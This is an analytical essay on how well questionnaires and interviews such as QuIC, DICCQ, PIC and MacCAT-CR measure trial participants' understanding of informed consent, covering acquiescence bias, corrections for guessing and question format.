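"Agree" is the right answer to 11 of the 16 statements that Atal and colleagues print, and to nine of the 14 that Schumacher and colleagues used. If every statement counts equally, someone who has read nothing and ticks "agree" for every statement scores 69 out of 100 on the longer version and 64 on the shorter. Averaging by domain could raise the 69 to the low seventies, depending on which statements share a domain.

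The Boston results point to the same figure by another route. Patients averaged 85.0 on the statements where "agree" was right and 68.3 on the others, with an overall mean of 79.7. If *w* is the share of the total that comes from "agree" statements, then

85.0*w* + 68.3(1 − *w*) = 79.7

and *w* is about 0.68. A person who agrees with everything gets full marks on that share and nothing on the rest, so she scores about 68. All in all, about 70 is what QuIC gives for agreeing with everything, and an equally ignorant person who admits it by ticking "unsure" gets 50.

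The Galway women averaged 72.4, so their scores alone don't distinguish them from people who agreed with whatever they read, but their individual answers do. People disagree with a statement when they are sure of the answer. Thirteen of the 15 Galway women correctly rejected the statement that they would have to stay in the trial even if they wanted to leave, and so did about 90 percent of the Boston patients.

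It is harder to say how people answer when they aren't sure. Survey researchers have long known that some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says. Schumacher and colleagues explain that five of their 14 statements are phrased negatively to prevent this from distorting the results, but it still does because the other nine are not. "Disagree" is the right answer to the three statements on which patients do worst: that everything is standard, that the treatment has been proven best and that the trial adds no risk. Boston patients averaged about 46 on those three and about 79 on the other two statements in the table, where "agree" is right. So most of the evidence for the misconception in QuIC comes from people agreeing with statements they should have rejected, which a habit of agreeing would also produce.

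The wording of a statement may matter a good deal. *Participants' understanding of a randomized controlled trial (RCT) through informed consent procedures* (Shiono et al., 2014) adapted QuIC for Japanese women in a trial of breast cancer screening. It reversed one of the difficult statements to say that neither screening method had been proven best, which made "agree" the right answer. About 72 percent of the women answered correctly. With the original wording, 30 percent of cancer patients in Boston and none in Galway did. The comparison is loose, because healthy women in a screening trial differ from cancer patients in many ways and may have had a better explanation. A proper test would give each version to a random half of the same patients.

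A patient could wrongly believe that their trial is standard, proven and no riskier than ordinary care, and still score well on the QuIC. If every statement counts equally, a patient who gets those three statements wrong and the other 11 right on the 14-statement version scores 79. Schumacher and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave the questionnaire to 50 cancer patients at a Rhode Island hospital. The mean score was 76.9, but 90, 86 and 80 percent of patients got those three statements wrong. In the Japanese trial the mean was 78.2, but only about one woman in seven was right about the experimental nature of the study or about its risks. Readers of a QuIC study should probably skip the mean and look at the results for individual statements.

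Correcting for guessing would not fix the mean, because the correction assumes that people who don't know the answer choose at random, and they may well lean towards "agree".

### Is it only a memory test?

Meisel and Roth's old complaint that closed-ended questionnaires only test memory is fair for some of QuIC's statements. One is that the consent form describes who will pay if the patient is injured. Others are that the form lists someone to contact and that the patient has been told how long the trial will last. A patient can get all of these right without knowing who pays, whom to call or when the trial ends, because she only needs to remember, or assume, that somebody covered the subject.

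In Boston, patients whose consent forms followed the National Cancer Institute's template scored about three points higher than the rest, after Joffe and colleagues adjusted for education and several other factors. Better-organised forms may help people understand, as the researchers inferred. But they had also drawn on the template when writing the questionnaire's statements, so some of those patients may have been recognising familiar phrases.

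The complaint is unfair when applied to the statements about standard and proven treatment. A consent form may never say outright that the treatment hasn't been proven best, so the patient has to infer it from the fact that researchers are comparing two treatments because they don't know which is better. Comprehension includes drawing simple inferences like this from disclosed facts. In Galway, 14 of the 15 women agreed that a main purpose of the trial was to find out which treatment was better, and 13 agreed that the treatment under study had already been proven best. At least 12 of them must have agreed with both. Those women knew the premise, so the problem wasn't memory. They either didn't draw the conclusion or weren't reading closely.

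Atal and colleagues suggest that some women may have had good reasons to call the trial drug, metformin, standard and proven. Doctors in some other countries already used it as a standard first treatment for diabetes in pregnancy, and some of the women knew this.

Studies of delay also provide weak evidence against the memory explanation. If QuIC mostly measured what people remembered of the form, those who took it later should have scored lower. Joffe and colleagues found no link between the score and the time since signing. Neither did Schumacher and colleagues, whose patients answered an average of 60 days after consent, with wide variation. Some forgetting could have gone unnoticed, though, because both studies compared different patients at different delays rather than following the same patients, and because recognising a sentence is easier than recalling it.

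QuIC tests comprehension in places but hardly tests appreciation. Joffe and colleagues left out the details of particular risks so that the same statements would suit many trials. As a result, none of the statements concerns what the treatment could do to the patient, how likely that is, or what it would mean for her. The closest is "There may not be direct medical benefit to me", which the word "may" makes very easy to accept. Leo, who can quote the bleeding figure, could correctly reject the statement that his trial adds no risk, because that statement is about the trial and he readily believes that other people in it will bleed.

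### Asking people how well they understood

Patients can rate their own understanding in a few minutes, but their ratings correlated only weakly with their tested scores in Boston (0.25) and Galway (0.21). The Galway sample of 15 women was too small to distinguish the correlation from zero, but all 15 rated themselves above their tested scores.

That last result is weaker than it looks, because the two scales use different units. A self-rating of 92 means that a woman mostly ticked "very well", not that she expected to get 92 percent of the statements right. The answers on single topics are more informative. Thirteen of the 15 women gave themselves the top mark for understanding which treatments were experimental, but none of the 15 correctly rejected the statement that everything in the trial was standard. The women did recognize that they didn't know who would pay for an injury. They rated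 their understanding of that topic at an average of only 3.2 out of 5, and eight of them ticked "unsure" on the matching statement.

Self-ratings seem able to reveal gaps that people are aware of, but they can't reveal false beliefs. Leo, for example, would give himself five out of five for understanding the risks.

Changing the consent materials can also affect test scores and self-rated understanding differently. Cohen, Byrom and colleagues reviewed 35 studies of digital consent in *Comparative Effectiveness of eConsent* (2023). In one study of 501 people, those who used digital materials scored no differently on QuIC from those who read a paper form, but they felt less confident that they had understood. In an earlier study of 200 people, the digital group scored higher but felt no more confident. Self-ratings alone would have suggested that the digital materials were harmful in the first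 case and useless in the second. The review therefore seems too generous to self-rating when it grades self-rating without any test as "moderate" evidence of comprehension and a quiz of five true-false questions as "limited".

Some questionnaires consist of self-ratings alone. Guarino, Lamping and colleagues (2006), in *A brief measure of perceived understanding of informed consent*, shortened one to four questions using answers from 1,086 participants in a trial for veterans with Gulf War illnesses. As the title indicates, the questions measure perceived understanding. They call the questionnaire "psychometrically sound", but Faisal and colleagues rate the evidence for it as low because the answers to the four questions aren't consistent enough with one another.

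### The Deaconess test and the Gambian questionnaire

The Deaconess Informed Consent Comprehension Test is older than QuIC. Miller and colleagues published it in 1996, after trying it on adults who were joining trials of drugs against infections. Examiners mark the answers, and when two examiners marked the same people, their scores correlated at 0.84. Joffe and colleagues thought the test was difficult to administer and score, and gave this as one reason for a new questionnaire.

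Faisal and colleagues count the Deaconess test's correlations with the Wechsler intelligence scale and the Wide Range Achievement Test, a measure of school skills such as reading, as evidence of its construct validity. But a test of understanding is supposed to measure something other than schooling. Some correlation is natural, since people who read well will understand more of a long form, but a test of pure reading ability would also correlate with those scales, probably more strongly. To show that the Deaconess test measures understanding of a trial, researchers would have to show that it detects differences between people who read equally well, for instance between those given a careful explanation and those given a hasty one.

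The QuIC has a milder form of the same problem. College-educated patients in Boston scored about five points higher than the others. In Rhode Island, the handful of patients who hadn't finished high school averaged 64, the same score a person would get by agreeing with everything on the version used there. Every other group averaged between 77 and 81.

A written quiz doesn't work for people who can't read, and in The Gambia many trial participants speak languages they seldom see written. The Digitised Informed Consent Comprehension Questionnaire (DICCQ) was designed for them. An interviewer with a laptop reads 26 questions aloud in the participant's own language, and the participant answers by speaking or by pointing to a symbol on the screen. It takes about 22 minutes, three times as long as QuIC. Retest agreement was 0.94, much higher than QuIC's 0.66. A later study, *An adapted instrument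 to assess informed consent comprehension among youth and parents*, adapted it for rural western Kenya.

Afolabi and colleagues used the questionnaire in a malaria trial, which they describe in *A multimedia consent tool for research participants in the Gambia* (2015). They say that the closed-ended and multiple-choice questions measure "recall" and the open-ended questions measure "understanding". Their "recall" is mostly recognition, but a researcher could still report the two separately. The papers disagree about how many questions are open-ended. Afolabi and colleagues count nine, whereas Cohen and colleagues and Faisal and colleagues both count seven, along with nine yes-or-no questions.

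Open-ended questions make it much harder to score well by agreeing, because "yes" doesn't answer a question like "What could happen to you if you take this drug?" This is probably the Gambian questionnaire's main advantage over QuIC, but open-ended questions require trained interviewers and judgement in the marking.

### How good is the evidence for these tools?

Faisal and colleagues found 16 tools with at least some reported information on both reliability and validity. They judged each against COSMIN, a set of international standards for health questionnaires. Three had strong evidence: the DICCQ, the Participatory and Informed Consent tool (PIC) and the Process and Quality of Informed Consent tool (P-QIC).

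| Tool | What the researcher scores | Evidence, according to Faisal and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuIC | The patient's ticks on a form | Low in one place, moderate in another |
| Deaconess test | The participant's answers, as marked by an examiner | Moderate |
| DICCQ | The participant's answers to an interviewer | High |
| PIC | A recording of the consent conversation, for both the explanation and signs of understanding | High |
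| P-QIC | How well the professional conducts the conversation | High |

Faisal and colleagues rate the quality of QuIC inconsistently. They call it "relatively low" in the abstract and "low" in the detailed table, but "moderate" in the discussion and conclusion. The table is the better guide because it gives reasons. Faisal and colleagues credit QuIC with expert agreement on its content, describe the retest results as mixed, and find too little information on everything else. They say the original validation had small retest samples and only indirect evidence of construct validity.

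"Low" here means there is little evidence for the questionnaire, so a good test that nobody had examined would get the same grade. The grades also don't follow mechanically from the entries in the table. The Deaconess test and a set of interviews from 1985 each have two favourable entries, but the test gets "moderate" and the interviews get "low".

One of the COSMIN criteria, internal consistency, also suits this subject rather badly. It is high when people who get one question right tend to get the others right. That makes sense for a questionnaire about depression, for example, because the questions are all supposed to reflect one underlying condition. But the facts in a consent form are separate. Knowing the name of the research nurse has little to do with knowing that the drug is unproven, so a quiz that covered both could have low internal consistency and still be fair.

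The oddest result in a review of how to measure what participants understand is the high grade for P-QIC, which measures disclosure. An observer watches a consent conversation and marks 16 points as done well, done, done poorly or not done. The developers tested it on scripted videos in which volunteer actors played both parts, so there were no real participants whose understanding they could measure. P-QIC could be very useful for training doctors, and it could also answer Meisel and Roth's complaint that hardly anyone recorded what the doctors said. But a doctor can explain everything well to a patient who isn't listening, so a good result doesn't show whether Leo believes that he could bleed.

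PIC comes closer. A researcher listens to a recording of the real conversation, or reads a transcript, and scores each of 25 items, with up to three points for what the recruiter explained and up to three more for the understanding the patient showed. The recording would include Leo's remark that his cardiologist would never suggest something that could hurt him, but a QuIC form would not. PIC's weakness is that a patient who listens quietly and understands everything gives the researcher very little to score.

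It is still unclear what a tool should cover. In *Patient reported measures of informed consent for clinical trials*, Gillies, Duthie and colleagues (2018) reviewed 14 questionnaires containing 179 items. Only three of the developers had set out a theory of what they were measuring, and eight reported none. Gillies and colleagues sorted the items into five domains, including one called "Consequences", and found that coverage of the domains varied widely between questionnaires. They also quote the European Union's regulation on clinical trials, under which "it shall be verified that the subject has understood the information", and point out that it doesn't specify how.

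An investigator who has to check participants' understanding will consider how much time each method takes. Scoring one conversation with PIC takes a trained researcher about 56 minutes, so a trial with 200 participants would need nearly 190 hours of scoring. Patients complete QuIC themselves in about seven minutes.

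## Experiments that change the question format, the reward or the delay

A seven-minute questionnaire would save time if its score meant the same as one based on an hour of careful listening. To test whether it does, researchers can give everyone the same explanation, then give some people true-false statements and others open-ended questions. They have also paid people for right answers, corrected their mistakes, and repeated the same quiz months later.

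### True-false and open-ended questions in Tanzania

For *Comparison of Closed-Ended, Open-Ended, and Perceived Informed Consent Comprehension Measures* (2014), MacQueen, Chen and colleagues recruited 80 women aged 18 to 35 in the Mwanza region of Tanzania. A research assistant read each woman a long Kiswahili consent form for an imaginary trial of a daily pill to prevent HIV. The researchers had randomly assigned half the women to a true-false test and half to open-ended questions about the same 39 points.

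Women in the true-false group heard 39 statements, such as "The study staff will know who receives which pill", and answered true or false. In the open-ended group, the interviewer asked broad questions such as "What are women being asked to do in this study?", followed up with "Anything else?", and ticked each point the woman mentioned. The true-false group averaged 32.4 out of 39 and the open-ended group 23.8. The two groups rated the material about equally easy to understand, so the difference in scores probably comes from the question format.

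Part of it must come from guessing. Suppose a woman knows *K* of the *N* points and guesses the rest at random. She gets half of her guesses right, so

right answers = *K* + (*N* − *K*)/2

wrong answers = (*N* − *K*)/2

and right minus wrong equals *K*, the number she knew. This is the standard correction for guessing on a true-false test. MacQueen and colleagues don't apply it, so the corrected figures here are the writer's own arithmetic. The true-false group had 32.4 right and 6.6 wrong on average, which gives 25.8. The gap between the groups shrinks from 8.6 points to 2.0, and with only 40 women in each group, a true gap of zero would fit the data well.

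The correction also makes the two tests' score ranges nearly the same. Uncorrected true-false scores ran from 23 to 39, while open-ended scores ran from 3 to 38. MacQueen and colleagues take the wider variation as a sign that the open-ended test is less reliable, but guessing raises the lowest true-false scores. After the correction, the lowest is 7.

| Subject | Points | Statements for which "true" is right | True-false mean | Corrected (own arithmetic) | Open-ended mean |
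| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose of the research | 6 | 4 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Procedures | 9 | 6 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Risks | 8 | 6 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Benefits | 8 | 6 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| Confidentiality | 3 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Whom to contact | 2 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Freedom to refuse or leave | 3 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| All | 39 | 27 | 32.4 | 25.8 | 23.8 |

Most of the remaining gap is in the benefits score. To earn all eight points there, a woman had to list eight items in reply to one question and three short prompts. The items included free condoms, HIV tests and examinations, and the possibility of no direct benefit. MacQueen and colleagues suggest that open-ended questions may work less well when the answer is a list. A woman may know that the condoms are free but not think it worth mentioning.

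The gap reverses on the freedom to refuse or leave. One of the three statements was that a woman's decision about joining would affect her access to care, and "false" was scored as correct. But MacQueen and colleagues point out that care may be better inside a trial than outside it, so a woman who answered "true" could have been describing her district accurately.

A habit of agreeing could also explain the reversal. This is the only subject on which "false" was usually the right answer, so women who said "true" when unsure would lose points on it and gain them on nearly every other subject. A woman who agreed with all 39 statements would score 27, or 69 percent, about the same as someone would score by agreeing with everything on QuIC.

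That habit would distort the correction here too. Suppose every woman said "true" whenever she didn't know. The group would then have got all 27 true statements right, and the other 5.4 correct answers would have come from the 12 false ones. That would mean the women knew 45 percent of the answers, or about 17.5 of the 39. But the women in the open-ended group mentioned 23.8 points on average, and random assignment should have made the groups about equally knowledgeable, so this assumption is too extreme. False beliefs have the opposite effect on the estimate. A woman who is sure of something untrue gets the statement wrong every time, and the correction then subtracts a point for something she did know.

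The 25.8 figure is rough, but it is a better basis for comparison than 32.4. Using it makes the Tanzanian result much weaker evidence that true-false tests hide widespread ignorance, because most of the extra points are what one would expect from guessing.

The correction works for averages, but a nurse can't use it to identify which of a particular woman's right answers were lucky guesses. The nurse would need to know that before deciding what to explain again.

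### When the same people take both kinds of test

Lindegger, Quayle and colleagues (2012), in *A mixed-methods assessment of understanding (AoU) tool for AIDS vaccine trials*, gave both kinds of question to the same 35 adults at two research centres in southern Africa. The questions covered four difficult ideas from a hypothetical vaccine trial: the possibility that a vaccinated person tests positive for HIV without being infected, the need for contraception, the danger of feeling falsely protected, and the possibility that the vaccine makes infection more likely.

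On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores on the closed-ended questions ranged from 0.73 to 0.84, and on the open-ended questions from 0.4 to 0.6. The closed-ended score was higher for every idea. If each closed-ended question had two possible answers, the same correction turns a score of *p* into 2*p* − 1 (again own arithmetic):

| Idea | Closed-ended | Corrected | Open-ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
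| Risk of a false positive test | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.4 |
| Need for contraception | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.6 |

A large gap remains for the false positive test, while for contraception the gap reverses. People may find contraception easy to talk about because nearly everyone already knows what it is and why a trial might require it. A false positive is a less familiar idea, and someone could recognise the sentence "the vaccine may cause a positive HIV test" without being able to explain how a healthy person comes to test positive. Guessing can't account for the false positive gap, but one would expect such a gap if the closed-ended questions let people pass on recognition alone.

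The two formats also ranked people differently. Total scores on the two formats correlated at 0.62, but scores on single ideas correlated below 0.4 or too weakly to distinguish from zero. Scores on single ideas are noisy with so few people and questions, so some of the disagreement is chance. Still, a researcher looking for volunteers who had misunderstood the false positive would get different names from the two tests.

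An earlier South African study by Lindegger's group, reported in aidsmap's *HIV vaccine trials*, compared four ways of measuring understanding in 59 people, most of them candidates for early vaccine trials. Nearly all had finished high school. They rated their own understanding, answered three true-false statements on each of seven subjects, explained the trial as if to a friend (a narrative), and responded to vignettes, short stories about an invented participant who, for instance, wants to leave the trial. The researchers judged understanding "good enough" for consent in 86 percent of people by self-rating, 82 percent by the true-false checklist, 69 percent by narrative and 67 percent by vignette.

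The pass mark for the three statements determines how much of this gap guessing could explain. If two right answers were enough, half of the people who guessed every answer would pass, and the corrected figure for the checklist would be 64 percent, slightly below the figures for the narratives and vignettes. If a person needed all three, one guesser in eight would pass, and the corrected figure would be 79 percent.

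The wrong answers are more informative than the percentages. One participant had passed the checklist on placebos but said in the narrative that he or she couldn't tell a placebo from the vaccine, and thought it "clear that both protect". Another had passed on false positives but, when asked to explain a woman's false positive test, said that "she was not faithful". The first belief could lead someone to stop using condoms, and the second could end a marriage. Correcting for guessing would not have revealed either belief, because a wrong tick doesn't show what the person thinks instead.

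### Separate scores for recall and understanding

Some researchers have tried to separate memory from understanding within a single questionnaire. In *Evaluation of the quality of informed consent in a vaccine field trial*, Minnies, Hawkridge and colleagues (2008) tested 192 mothers in a rural part of South Africa's Western Cape within an hour after the mothers agreed to let researchers take their babies' blood for a tuberculosis study. To measure "recall", they asked the mothers nine questions with three answer choices each, which strictly speaking tests recognition rather than recall. To measure "understanding", they asked the mothers to mark eight statements true, false or not sure.

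The median score was 66.7 percent for recall and 75 percent for understanding. It would be odd if people understood more than they could recognise, so the understanding questions were probably easier to guess. On average, a guesser gets a third of the three-option recall questions right and half of the true-false understanding questions. The median for recall was six right out of nine. With three options, the correction for guessing subtracts half a point for each wrong answer, which leaves 4.5 out of 9, or 50 percent. The median for understanding was six right out of eight. With true-false questions, the correction subtracts a full point for each wrong answer, so if the other two answers were wrong guesses, the score is 4 out of 8, the same 50 percent as for recall.

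The wording of questions about benefits matters a lot, even when the same people answer them within minutes. When Minnies and colleagues asked what benefits were available, 37 percent of mothers correctly chose "There are no immediate benefits", barely more than by guessing, and 51 percent chose protection against tuberculosis. Some 52 percent correctly denied that they had enrolled because their child might get better treatment, but 73 percent agreed that they had enrolled "even though my baby will receive no extra treatment". The questions don't all test quite the same fact, since protection isn't treatment. Still, depending on the question, a researcher could report that about a third, half or three-quarters of the mothers knew that the study wouldn't help their babies.

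Some statements in the understanding part measured something other than understanding. One was that the mother would take part again if given the choice, and "true" was the expected answer. A mother who understood everything but regretted saying yes would lose a point.

In *A multimedia consent tool for research participants in the Gambia*, Afolabi and colleagues report recall and understanding only as a combined score, so their malaria study offers a less clean comparison than it could have. People who watched a video explanation had a median score of 64 percent, against 40 percent for those who heard the usual spoken one. The figures don't show whether the video helped people understand the trial or mostly helped them remember it.

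### Paying for right answers

Low scores can also come from people who weren't trying. David Festinger, an American psychologist, has tested this in drug courts, which supervise treatment for offenders with drug problems. *Neuropsychological functioning and recall of research consent information among drug court clients* (Festinger, 2007) found that 85 of these clients failed to recall more than 65 percent of the consent information within two weeks of joining a study. Recall correlated with verbal IQ, reading ability, memory and attention, so the low scores could be taken to mean that the participants weren't capable of doing much better.

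In *Monetary Incentives Improve Recall of Research Consent Information*, Festinger, Marlowe and colleagues (2009) randomly assigned 31 drug court clients to the usual consent procedure or to the same procedure with a promise of $5 for each of 15 items they could answer correctly a week later. The paid group recalled 65 percent and the unpaid group 42 percent. Festinger's 2017 slides, *Empirical Assessment of Informed Consent, Voluntariness, and Social Harms in Research*, break the scores down by topic. The difference was largest for risks and benefits, where the paid group got 55 percent correct and the unpaid group 15 percent. The groups were small, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain, but people like these could clearly learn more than the unpaid scores showed.

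The interpretation of the 42 percent depends on whether the money affected people during the consent conversation or during the quiz. Everyone knew before the conversation that a quiz would follow, and the paid group also knew about the money. They may have listened more carefully and so known more when they agreed to the study. Or they may have learned no more than the others but tried harder to remember it a week later, in which case the unpaid group knew more than its score showed. A third group, told about the payment only when the quiz began, would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

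A low score from an unpaid volunteer is poor evidence about capacity. It might reflect a reasonable judgement, since someone who has already decided that a study is harmless has little reason to memorise its list of discomforts. If that judgement were wrong, though, this is exactly the person a researcher would worry about.

Payment might raise comprehension, but these experiments measured only quiz scores. Festinger reproduces a quiz from another of his experiments, with 15 open-ended questions such as "What risks or discomforts may you face by participating in this study?" This wording is closer to the participant's own case than most, but someone like Leo could still answer by reciting the list from the form and collect his $5 without changing his mind about anything.

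### Correcting mistakes and asking again

Telling people which answers they got wrong is a more common way to improve consent than paying them. In *Corrected feedback* (Festinger, Dugosh and colleagues, 2010), 135 participants took a consent quiz two weeks after joining a study and again after one, two and three months. A randomly chosen half heard corrections to their mistakes and recalled more than the other half, both overall and on procedures, protections, and risks and benefits.

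Later the group combined the two methods. Festinger, Dugosh and colleagues (2013), in *Achieving New Levels of Recall in Consent to Research*, describe the earlier effects of payment and of feedback as "modest and not clinically significant", which is a cooler judgement than in the payment paper, where the effects were "all large". Both descriptions are defensible, since a 23-point rise is large by statistical convention but still left people missing a third of the items. The new experiment compared monthly quizzes that came with corrections and payment with monthly quizzes alone. Festinger's slides give the results for the first and fifth quizzes:

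| Share correct | Quizzes alone, first | Quizzes alone, fifth | With corrections and payment, first | With corrections and payment, fifth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All questions | 69% | 59% | 72% | 83% |
| Risks | 40% | 24% | 51% | 74% |
| Benefits | 33% | 19% | 43% | 55% |

According to the slides, the researchers expected the combination to work better than either method alone. The comparison can't show that, because nobody in it received only one of the two methods. It does show that answering the same quiz every month doesn't improve scores by itself, since recall of the risks fell by sixteen percentage points in the group that only took the quizzes.

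The Gambian scores also fell when Afolabi and colleagues repeated their questionnaire weekly for four weeks. They estimated that half the people who had heard the usual explanation would lose more than half their original score within about 41 days, compared with 67 days for those who had watched the video. Both figures are extrapolations, because follow-up ended at 28 days.

A valid test should show improvement when people learn something, so a higher score after a correction isn't suspicious in itself. But the test repeats the same questions, so someone who has heard "the answer to number 11 is headaches and loss of privacy" can give that answer next month without having thought about either. Different questions about the same facts would help. If people who had learned the list of risks could also say what a participant should do when one of them occurred, their improvement would reflect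 more than practice at the quiz.

### Three years of quizzes in Botswana

The largest set of repeated quizzes comes from a tuberculosis trial in Botswana. *Repeated Assessments of Informed Consent Comprehension among HIV-Infected Participants* (Chaisson, Kass and colleagues, 2011) analysed 5,555 true-false quizzes from 1,835 people with HIV. The trial compared six months of the drug isoniazid with three years, and some participants would take a placebo, a pill with no active drug. To join, a person had to answer at least 16 of 20 questions correctly. Those who failed talked to a nurse and tried once more.

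Eighty percent passed at the first attempt, and only 25 people failed twice. The pass mark of 16 out of 20 is less strict than it looks, however, because after correction for guessing it corresponds to knowing 12 of the answers. A person who knows ten answers and guesses the other ten has a 38 percent chance of passing the first time, and about a 61 percent chance of passing within two attempts even if she learns nothing from the nurse's explanation.

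Shorter quizzes are even easier to pass by luck. In the Kenyan study described in *Reported willingness to participate in a hypothetical HIV vaccine trial*, volunteers had two attempts to answer eight out of ten questions correctly. If those questions were true-false, someone who knew half the answers and guessed the rest would have a 75 percent chance of passing.

After enrolment, the Botswana participants retook the quiz at planned six-month intervals. They could no longer lose their place by failing, and nurses went over the relevant information with them. The pass rate was 63 percent on the second quiz, 72 percent on the third and 76 percent on the fourth. Repetition may have improved comprehension, as Chaisson and colleagues suggest, but there is no comparison group because every participant was supposed to take the repeated quizzes. The researchers acknowledge that people who understood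 the trial may have been more likely to stay in it, which would raise the pass rate even if nobody learned anything. If the quizzes did help, Festinger's results suggest that the improvement probably came mostly from the nurses' explanations.

Compared with enrolment, participants did better on the questions about giving urine samples and having their blood tested for liver damage, but worse on those about whether the drug might make them feel sick or carried a small risk of liver damage. They had seen the procedures for themselves at their monthly visits, while most had presumably only heard about the side effects. A participant who had taken the pills for two years without nausea might also answer "false" to "The isoniazid may make me sick" because it hadn't made her sick, and her answer would be scored as forgetting.

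The questions on placebos suggest that people can learn a definition without understanding what it means for them. At enrolment, about 80 percent correctly agreed that "A placebo is a sugar pill", but only about 65 percent correctly rejected "I will know whether I am taking a sugar pill". Subtracting the wrong answers leaves about 60 percent who knew the first fact and 30 percent who knew the second. A habit of agreeing could explain some of the difference, since the first statement is true and the second is false.

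Years later, Chaisson and colleagues asked eight people fluent in English and Setswana to check the translation of four questions. Five read the Setswana phrase for "sugar pill" as "diabetes pill". Yet people who took the quiz in Setswana did as well on both placebo questions as those who took it in English. The context may have made the meaning clear, as the translators suggested. Or many participants may have recognised a phrase from the consent discussion and agreed with it, whatever it meant to them.

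A second, more serious mistranslation turned the English statement that the medicine carried a very small chance of liver damage into a Setswana statement that it would help protect the liver. Until Chaisson and colleagues changed the answer key for their analysis, participants earned a point for believing the opposite of the truth. More than half of those who took the quiz in Setswana at enrolment had agreed with the statement. An open-ended question about the liver would probably have exposed the mistake within the first few interviews.

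### What open-ended questions penalise

Open-ended questions have their own biases. MacQueen and colleagues warn that cultural or gender norms may make some women reticent. One risk on their list was embarrassment at questions about sexual behaviour, and a woman who felt it might well not mention it to an interviewer. One woman in the open-ended group mentioned only three of the 39 points. She may have known almost nothing, or she may have kept her answers short because she was talking to a stranger and wanted to go home.

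When open-ended answers are scored against a list of required points, the score can depend on who marks them. The open-ended questions in Tanzania came from a checklist that the HIV Prevention Trials Network used in a trial of vaginal gels (HPTN, 2006). One required point is that the study "may not prove gels work". A participant who says "they are trying to find out if it works" has arguably grasped this, but some markers may not give her credit. Asking people to explain back what they were told has the same problem.

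Schooling may also affect scores on open-ended questions. Lindegger and colleagues conclude that these questions assessed understanding better than true-false ones, but for three of the four ideas they tested, the open-ended scores also tracked years of education more closely. This may be partly because guessing weakens the link on a true-false test, but educated people also have more practice explaining things to someone who is marking their answers. Researchers could check this by adding an open-ended question about something every participant knows well, such as how to get to the clinic. If more educated people score higher on that question too, the test is partly measuring how well people explain things.

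The evidence on schooling isn't consistent. Minnies and colleagues found that mothers who had completed Grade 7 had almost five times the odds of scoring at least 75 percent on the recall questions, but education didn't predict the understanding score. They take this as support for the view that people with little schooling can still understand consent. However, the understanding score may have been too crude to show a difference, because it was based on only eight statements, one of which was about willingness to take part again.

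The burden on participants seems small, at least for ordinary quizzes. *Are there adverse consequences of quizzing during informed consent for HIV research?* (Sugarman, Corneli and colleagues, 2011) surveyed 525 people who had taken a comprehension quiz before joining a trial for injecting drug users in China and Thailand. Six percent had felt pressured and 5 percent anxious. Almost all thought a quiz was a good way to check whether someone understood.

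In *Training trial staff in the use of a mixed method assessment*, Mbogua, Mebrahtu and colleagues (2012) trained doctors and counsellors in Kenya, Uganda and Rwanda to use true-false questions for simple facts and open-ended scenarios for difficult ones. They believe that true-false forms "most likely measure memory only". That is too strong, given how much of the gap between formats guessing can explain, but using each format for a different purpose is sensible. A true-false question can quickly establish whether someone knows how often to visit the clinic, while a scenario can reveal that someone thinks placebos protect against HIV. The staff at first worried about the cost, the time, the skill required and how many volunteers the test would screen out. Practising with the test eased their doubts, but they found that they needed to understand the trial much better themselves to judge the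 answers.

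## Interviews and scales that ask how the facts apply to the person

The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research (MacCAT-CR) depends on an examiner's judgement throughout, because people answer in their own words. Appelbaum and Grisso developed it to help researchers decide whether someone is capable of consenting to a trial. They had already written a similar interview for treatment decisions, the MacCAT-T. Both interviews score appreciation separately, unlike the QuIC. The MacCAT-CR appears to be the most widely used instrument for formally assessing capacity to consent to research, according to *Decision-making capacity for research participation among addicted people* (Morán-Sánchez, Luna and colleagues, 2016).

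### How the interview works

Researchers first adapt the MacCAT-CR to their trial by filling in details such as the trial's purpose, procedures and risks. The interviewer then explains the trial to the participant and asks questions about it. Each answer earns 2 points if it is adequate, 1 if it is partly right and 0 if it is inadequate.

| Scale | Questions | Range | What the participant has to do |
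| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding | 13 | 0 to 26 | Explain the facts of the trial, such as its purpose and risks |
| Appreciation | 3 | 0 to 6 | Tell the interviewer whether those facts apply to him or her |
| Reasoning | 4 | 0 to 8 | Compare joining with the alternatives and describe what each would mean in everyday life |
| Expressing a choice | 1 | 0 to 2 | State a decision |

The interview takes about 15 to 20 minutes. It has no pass mark, so somebody still has to decide whether a person who scores 21, 3 and 5 on the first three scales is capable of consenting.

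Since the interviewer explains the trial as part of the test, a low score can't simply mean that nobody had told the participant the facts. Meisel and Roth could not rule that out for the older studies. *Method for a Study of Therapeutic Misconception* (Grisso, 2002) gives a further reason to control the explanation. Grisso's team found that the research protocol, the consent form and the recruiter often gave conflicting accounts of a trial's conditions.

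The interviewer's fresh explanation also limits what a high score shows. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* (Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen, 2013) reviews a 1999 study of 26 women with depression who had joined a psychotherapy trial. The women averaged 23.3 out of 26 on understanding, but they had already heard two full explanations of the trial, and the interviewer went over the main points again before they answered. Their scores show what they could understand after repeated explanation, which may be more than they understood when they signed.

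### What the appreciation questions detect

In the psychotherapy trial, every woman first had weekly sessions for four to six months. The researchers then randomly assigned her to weekly, fortnightly or monthly sessions for two years. The table lists paraphrases of the three appreciation questions, with invented answers that should earn full marks.

| What the interviewer asked | A good answer | What the woman need not have thought about |
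| --- | --- | --- |
| Does she believe the researchers invited her mainly for her own benefit? | "No, they want to learn how often people need therapy." | Whether joining is a good idea for her |
| Does she believe she will see her therapist as often as the therapist thinks best? | "No, they'll pick my schedule at random." | How she would cope with one session a month |
| What does she believe would happen if she left the study? | "I could stop, and I'd look for treatment elsewhere." | How hard it might be to find any |

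Each question can reveal a false belief about the woman's own case. This makes the questions better than a statement like "some participants will have monthly sessions", which she could accept while assuming that her therapist would never let her be one of them. But she could answer all three correctly without having imagined being in the third week of a month, with her depression coming back and her next session nine days away.

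None of the three questions is about a risk. If the cardiologist used them with Leo, she would probably hear that he thinks the trial is for his benefit. But she wouldn't learn that he thinks he can't bleed unless he mentioned it or she added her own question.

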